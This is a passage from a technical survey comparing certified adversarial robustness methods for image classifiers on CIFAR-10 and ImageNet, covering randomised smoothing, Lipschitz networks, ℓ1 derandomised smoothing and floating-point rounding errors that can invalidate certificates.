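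For each radius, the table reports the best score from three noise levels, so the scores in one row may come from different classifiers. The diffusion method leads at radii 0.25 and 0.5 but not at 0.75.

### Choosing the noise for each image

Increasing the noise level σ allows larger certified radii but makes more images unrecognisable. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let σ depend on the image. This would normally invalidate the proof, because an attacker might change σ by changing the image. They prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball.

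One method uses randomised smoothing twice. The first smoothed network selects the noise level σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and its votes certify a radius within which that choice can't change. The second classifies the image using the selected σ and certifies another radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the failure probabilities of the two certificates add up.

After fine-tuning, one such classifier certified 57.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 45.3% at 0.5 and 34.2% at 0.75. It scored higher than an earlier method that adapts the noise, but well below the method of Carlini and colleagues. Its advantage over a fixed σ is also limited. In the same experiments, the ready-made diffusion method with σ fixed at 0.5 had higher certified accuracy than the fine-tuned dual method at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, and higher accuracy on unperturbed images. The dual method did better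 at radii of 1.75 and above, where the method with σ fixed at 0.5 certified no images.

Sun and colleagues also measured 57.0% at radius 0.5 for the ready-made networks, compared with the 63.0% that Carlini and colleagues reported. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies instead of 100,000, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference, because certification at this radius requires about 98.2% agreement with 10,000 copies and about 97.9% with 100,000.

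*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the noise between pixels. The certified region then extends further along the pixels that get more noise. The radius of the largest ball inside it depends on the pixel with the least noise, so a larger region doesn't necessarily mean a larger radius.

### Scores at comparable radii

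Papers on smoothing report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 0.25 and 0.5, while papers on Lipschitz networks use 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The scores are still partly comparable, because a classifier's certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. Its score at 0.5 is therefore a lower bound on its score at 108/255 (0.424). The table compares the fine-tuned diffusion method with the largest LipNeXt network, which holds the deterministic record. Both diffusion scores are reported with the same standard accuracy, 91.2%, which suggests that they belong to one classifier.

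| ℓ2 radius | Diffusion smoothing (2022) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard accuracy) | 91.2% | 92.7% |
| 36/255 = 0.141 | at least 79.3% | 81.7% |
| 0.25 | 79.3% | 68.6% to 81.7% |
| 72/255 = 0.282 | 65.5% to 79.3% | 68.6% |
| 108/255 = 0.424 | at least 65.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | at most 55.8% |

At a radius of 108/255, smoothing leads by at least 9.7 percentage points. The bounds don't show which method has the higher certified accuracy at the two smaller radii. If smoothing's certified accuracy falls linearly between radii of 0.25 and 0.5, it is about 77.5% at 72/255, or nine points above LipNeXt.

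Part of this lead may come from data. Carlini and colleagues used an 87-million-parameter classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and it reached 97.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. LipNeXt used outside photographs only indirectly, when filtering its generated training images.

Smoothing also leads without outside data. Boosting certifies 60.4% at radius 0.5, and therefore at least 60.4% at the smaller radius of 108/255, where the best deterministic network without extra data certifies 49.0%. This suggests that the method itself has an advantage at larger ℓ2 radii. One reason, according to Cohen and colleagues, is that smoothing permits larger base networks and doesn't restrict what they can represent.

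The gap is wider on ImageNet. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the diffusion method certifies 54.3% of a sample of 1,000 images, while the largest LipNeXt network, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4%. The training data again differ.

The CIFAR-10 comparison may understate smoothing's current performance. Sun and colleagues list the diffusion method and two others from 2023 as the state of the art at small radii, and newer methods may have raised the scores further.

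### Time per image

LipNeXt certifies an image with one run of the network. Carlini and colleagues, using randomised smoothing, processed 825 noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 graphics processor. At 100,000 copies per image, certifying one image takes about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images takes 14 days on one processor. De Palma needed less than 8 hours to run branch and bound, the slowest deterministic method in common use, on a network trained for certification at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

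The time per image falls in proportion to the number of noisy copies. With 10,000 copies, Sun and colleagues needed an average of 14.1 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing and 22.6 seconds for the dual method, on a consumer graphics card. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations of smoothing have used 1,000 images or fewer because of the computation required, though Carlini and colleagues used the full CIFAR-10 test set.

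A user who needs only a prediction can use far fewer noisy copies. Running the classifier on a hundred would take about an eighth of a second at the speed Carlini and colleagues report. This is still a hundred times the computation of a single run, and the classifier abstains more often with so few copies.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. It replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. But smoothing noise moves samples far from the image, where the linear approximation may be wrong. Without a proven limit on this error, the resulting radius is an estimate and not a certificate.

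### Why smoothing is weak at ℓ∞ radius 8/255

Like any ℓ2 certificate, a Gaussian smoothing certificate covers an ℓ∞ ball only if its own radius is at least √d times as large, where d is the number of input values. Hong and colleagues accordingly list the ℓ∞ radius as

σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d.

In the CIFAR-10 example with 100,000 unanimous votes, the ℓ2 radius of 0.95 therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.017, or 4.4/255.

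A better proof can't improve this formula without more information about the network. The optimality theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that if only the votes are known, then for each corner of the ℓ∞ ball beyond the certified ℓ2 radius, some base classifier with those votes fails there. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise with the same σ for every pixel value, and it doesn't apply to a proof that also uses the network's weights.

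Other kinds of noise have the same problem. Suppose the noise on each value is independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and an attacker raises every value by ε. The average of all d values then rises by ε, while the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only s/√d. A base classifier could therefore use the average to tell noisy copies of the original image from noisy copies of the altered one, and label them differently.

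This argument yields a limit. Let the classifier switch labels when the average has risen by ε/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, it gives the wrong one of the two labels with probability at most 4s²/(dε²) on either image. If that is no more than 1 − p, the classifier has a vote share of at least p on the original but changes its majority on the altered image. Vote shares alone therefore can't certify an ℓ∞ radius larger than

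2s / √(d(1 − p)).

For fixed s and p, the limit shrinks with the square root of the dimension, as the Gaussian radius does. It is much looser than the Gaussian formula, so it doesn't show that Gaussian noise is the best choice. The argument assumes independent noise and uses only the votes.

The problem remains for some noise distributions whose radius formulas, in the table by Hong and colleagues, don't contain the dimension d. For noise whose density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), the ℓ∞ radius is λ ln(1/(2(1 − p))). The largest entry of such noise averages dλ, so keeping the noise on each pixel value fixed requires a smaller λ in higher dimensions. If the standard deviation per value is about 0.25, λ is 0.00014 on CIFAR-10. At p = 0.99, the certified radius is then about a seventh of one brightness level, whereas Gaussian noise of the same strength gives a radius of 2.7 levels.

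Smoothing is still competitive at small ℓ∞ radii. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, so the fine-tuned diffusion method certifies at least 65.5% of the images at that ℓ∞ radius. AD-CERT, the best deterministic method at 2/255, certifies 65.08%, but it does not use the pretrained classifier and needs far less computation per image.

Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 through smoothing requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The dual method of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.8% of the images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, while SortNet certifies 40.39% at 8/255 without extra data. Sun and colleagues mention another smoothing model that performs better at large radii, so 8.8% is not the best smoothing can do, but matching SortNet would take more than four times that figure.

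### Smoothing without sampling in the ℓ1 norm

The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Levine and Feizi showed in 2021 that smoothing can produce a deterministic certificate in this norm.

Instead of adding noise, the method picks a threshold for each pixel value and reveals to the base classifier only the threshold and whether the value lies above it. Let each threshold be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to K, for a whole number K. If the attacker changes a pixel value by 0.1, the classifier receives different information only when the threshold lies between the old and new values, which has probability 0.1/K. Adding these probabilities over all pixels gives

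probability that anything changes ≤ ‖δ‖₁/K.

Each changed vote can switch from the leading class to the second. If these classes have vote shares p_A and p_B, the certified ℓ1 radius is K(p_A − p_B)/2.

The sum is a valid bound even if the thresholds depend on one another. One random number can therefore set all 3,072 thresholds, by adding a fixed offset for each pixel and wrapping round at K. Since pixel values are multiples of 1/255, only 255K values of that number give different results. The method runs the network for each of these values and counts the votes exactly, so no confidence bound is necessary.

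With K = 1, it needs 255 runs, and a unanimous vote certifies an ℓ1 radius of 0.5. With K = 4, it needs 1,020 runs and can certify a radius of up to 2, but three quarters of the thresholds lie above 1 and give no information about their pixels. The certificate covers only altered images whose pixel values are also multiples of 1/255, as they are in ordinary image files.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists CIFAR-10 results for Yang and colleagues' 2020 randomised smoothing method, which adds uniform noise. The method certified 69.8% of the images at ℓ1 radius 0.5, 43.7% at 2 and 29.2% at 3.

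These ℓ1 certificates are of little use against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 36/255 has an ℓ1 norm of 7.8 if it is spread evenly over the image, and a perturbation within ℓ∞ radius 2/255 can have an ℓ1 norm as large as 24.

### Combining smoothing with deterministic methods

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine Lipschitz layers with smoothing in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. Their defence, HyCAS, uses 1-Lipschitz convolutions and adds noise both to the image and inside the network. They report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 70.1% at ℓ2 radius 0.25 and 56.7% at 0.5.

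These scores may be unreliable. Dhar and colleagues' certificate divides the difference between the two highest logits by 4, which is correct only if the whole network enlarges distances by a factor of at most 2. They show that each block has this limit and state that a stack of blocks has it too. But Lipschitz constants multiply from block to block, so ten blocks could enlarge distances by a factor of 1,024.

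HyCAS probably relies on that certificate to certify 8.52% of the images at radius 2 with σ = 0.25. A majority vote alone would need Φ⁻¹(p) = 8 to certify that radius, which would take more than 10¹⁶ noisy copies of each image, all classified the same way.

Another way to combine the methods is to use one network to choose between others. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier system from 2021 that chooses between an ordinary network and a robust one and certifies the choice deterministically. For future work, they propose using a smoothed network to choose between several deterministically certified ones. The prediction would be safe within the smaller of two radii, one for the choice and one for the chosen network's answer.

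A smoothed network could choose which of several deterministically certified networks classifies each image. This could help when the networks succeed on different images, as do the six ReLU networks that Mao and colleagues compared. To cover ℓ∞ radius 2/255, the smoothed network would have to certify its choice at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The combined certificate would be probabilistic, and nobody has yet shown how much certified accuracy would rise.

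### When rounding breaks a proof

A deterministic certificate involves no sampling, but its proof usually treats the network as a function of real numbers, whereas computers round almost every result. The common float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, so each step can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 in 100 million. This rounding can affect both the network's output and the verifier's calculation.

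Researchers have found false certificates of both kinds. Murray (2026) reviews this work in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. In 2021, Jia and Rinard got complete verifiers to issue false certificates for images almost exactly at the certified distance from the decision boundary. Others built networks with hidden triggers that a verifier does not detect, including one activated by the order in which the computer adds numbers. In 2024, Jin and colleagues showed that rounding in the certifier can make a certified radius too large, and found adversarial examples within such radii. α,β-CROWN, which verified AD-CERT's results, is among the tools that assume exact arithmetic.

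Lipschitz certificates usually underestimate robustness, which leaves some room for error and might make them safer. Murray tested this on a certifier that has a machine-checked proof and does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. On networks for CIFAR-10 and two simpler datasets, he found pairs of inputs that disproved its certificates, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, he searched around the certified test images for 8-bit images that the network classified differently and found none.

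An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added 4 million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but float32 numbers near 4 million are 0.25 apart, so rounding loses much of the information in the activations. The network's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the certifier did not detect the change because added constants don't affect a Lipschitz constant. Murray's search then refuted 370 (7.9%) of the network's certificates on test images at ℓ2 radius 0.141.

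His repair keeps the Lipschitz constant L and adds a bound E on the rounding error. The certifier accepts an image only if

margin > Lε + E,

where L is here the constant for the difference between two logits, and E covers the original image and every point in the ball. The repaired certifier rejected all the false certificates in his tests. The table shows its cost for the unmodified CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141.

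| What the certificate covers | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| exact arithmetic | 35.95% |
| float32, with worst-case error bounds | 16.96% |
| float32, with the error at the image measured in float64 | 25.57% |
| float32, with the size of the activations measured as well | 27.52% |
| the same network run in float64 | 35.95% |

Running the network in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, removes the loss completely. If the network stays in float32, a single float64 run can measure how far its output is from the correct one, which recovers more than half of the loss. This is practical for a fixed test set, but it adds work for each new image. Checking an image takes between 6 and 14 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray's proofs are machine-checked, but the Python program that produced these figures is not.

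The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from the task, since a network of the same design lost less than one point on handwritten characters. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, which can be 207 times the certified radius on CIFAR-10 but only 35 times on the characters. Murray's network is small and fully connected, with a standard accuracy of 57.74%, so the figures don't show how much LipNeXt would lose.

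Low precision would be a problem for LipNeXt, however. Murray's certifier rejects a network if the number of inputs to any layer, multiplied by the format's largest relative error, is 1 or more. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight binary digits of precision. For layers with 2,896 channels, the product is about 11. Training in bfloat16 does no harm if the finished network runs in a more precise format, but the certifier would have to measure the Lipschitz constants of the rounded weights instead of assuming they are exactly 1.

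Tighter bounds can lose even more certified accuracy to rounding errors. Murray also tested GPUPoly, a verifier that computes linear bounds for each neuron, on an ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the same ℓ2 ball. Certified accuracy fell from 41.26% in exact arithmetic to 3.00% after accounting for most float32 errors, because the allowances for rounding build up with every multiplication in the analysis.

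SortNet would probably lose very little certified accuracy if its certificates accounted for floating-point rounding. Its neurons mostly subtract, compare and pick the largest values, and comparing numbers involves no rounding. Each layer therefore adds only a few rounding errors, which should be small relative to the margin of about 0.063 needed for certification at 8/255.

Smoothing has an advantage here, because its theorem places no conditions on the base classifier. A network that rounds its results is still a function from images to classes, so rounding inside it doesn't affect the certificate.

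The theorem behind randomised smoothing requires exact Gaussian noise, but a computer can produce only finitely many values. In principle, the last digits of a noisy pixel value could reveal which image it came from, and a pathological base classifier could use them.

Rounding each noisy value to the nearest multiple of 1/255 solves this for ordinary image files. The original values are already multiples of 1/255, so rounding the sum gives the same result as adding rounded noise. The program can therefore draw the rounded noise directly as whole numbers and add it without error. The theorem still applies because the rounding step can be treated as part of the base classifier. Any error in the probabilities used to draw the whole numbers still adds to the chance that the certificate is wrong.
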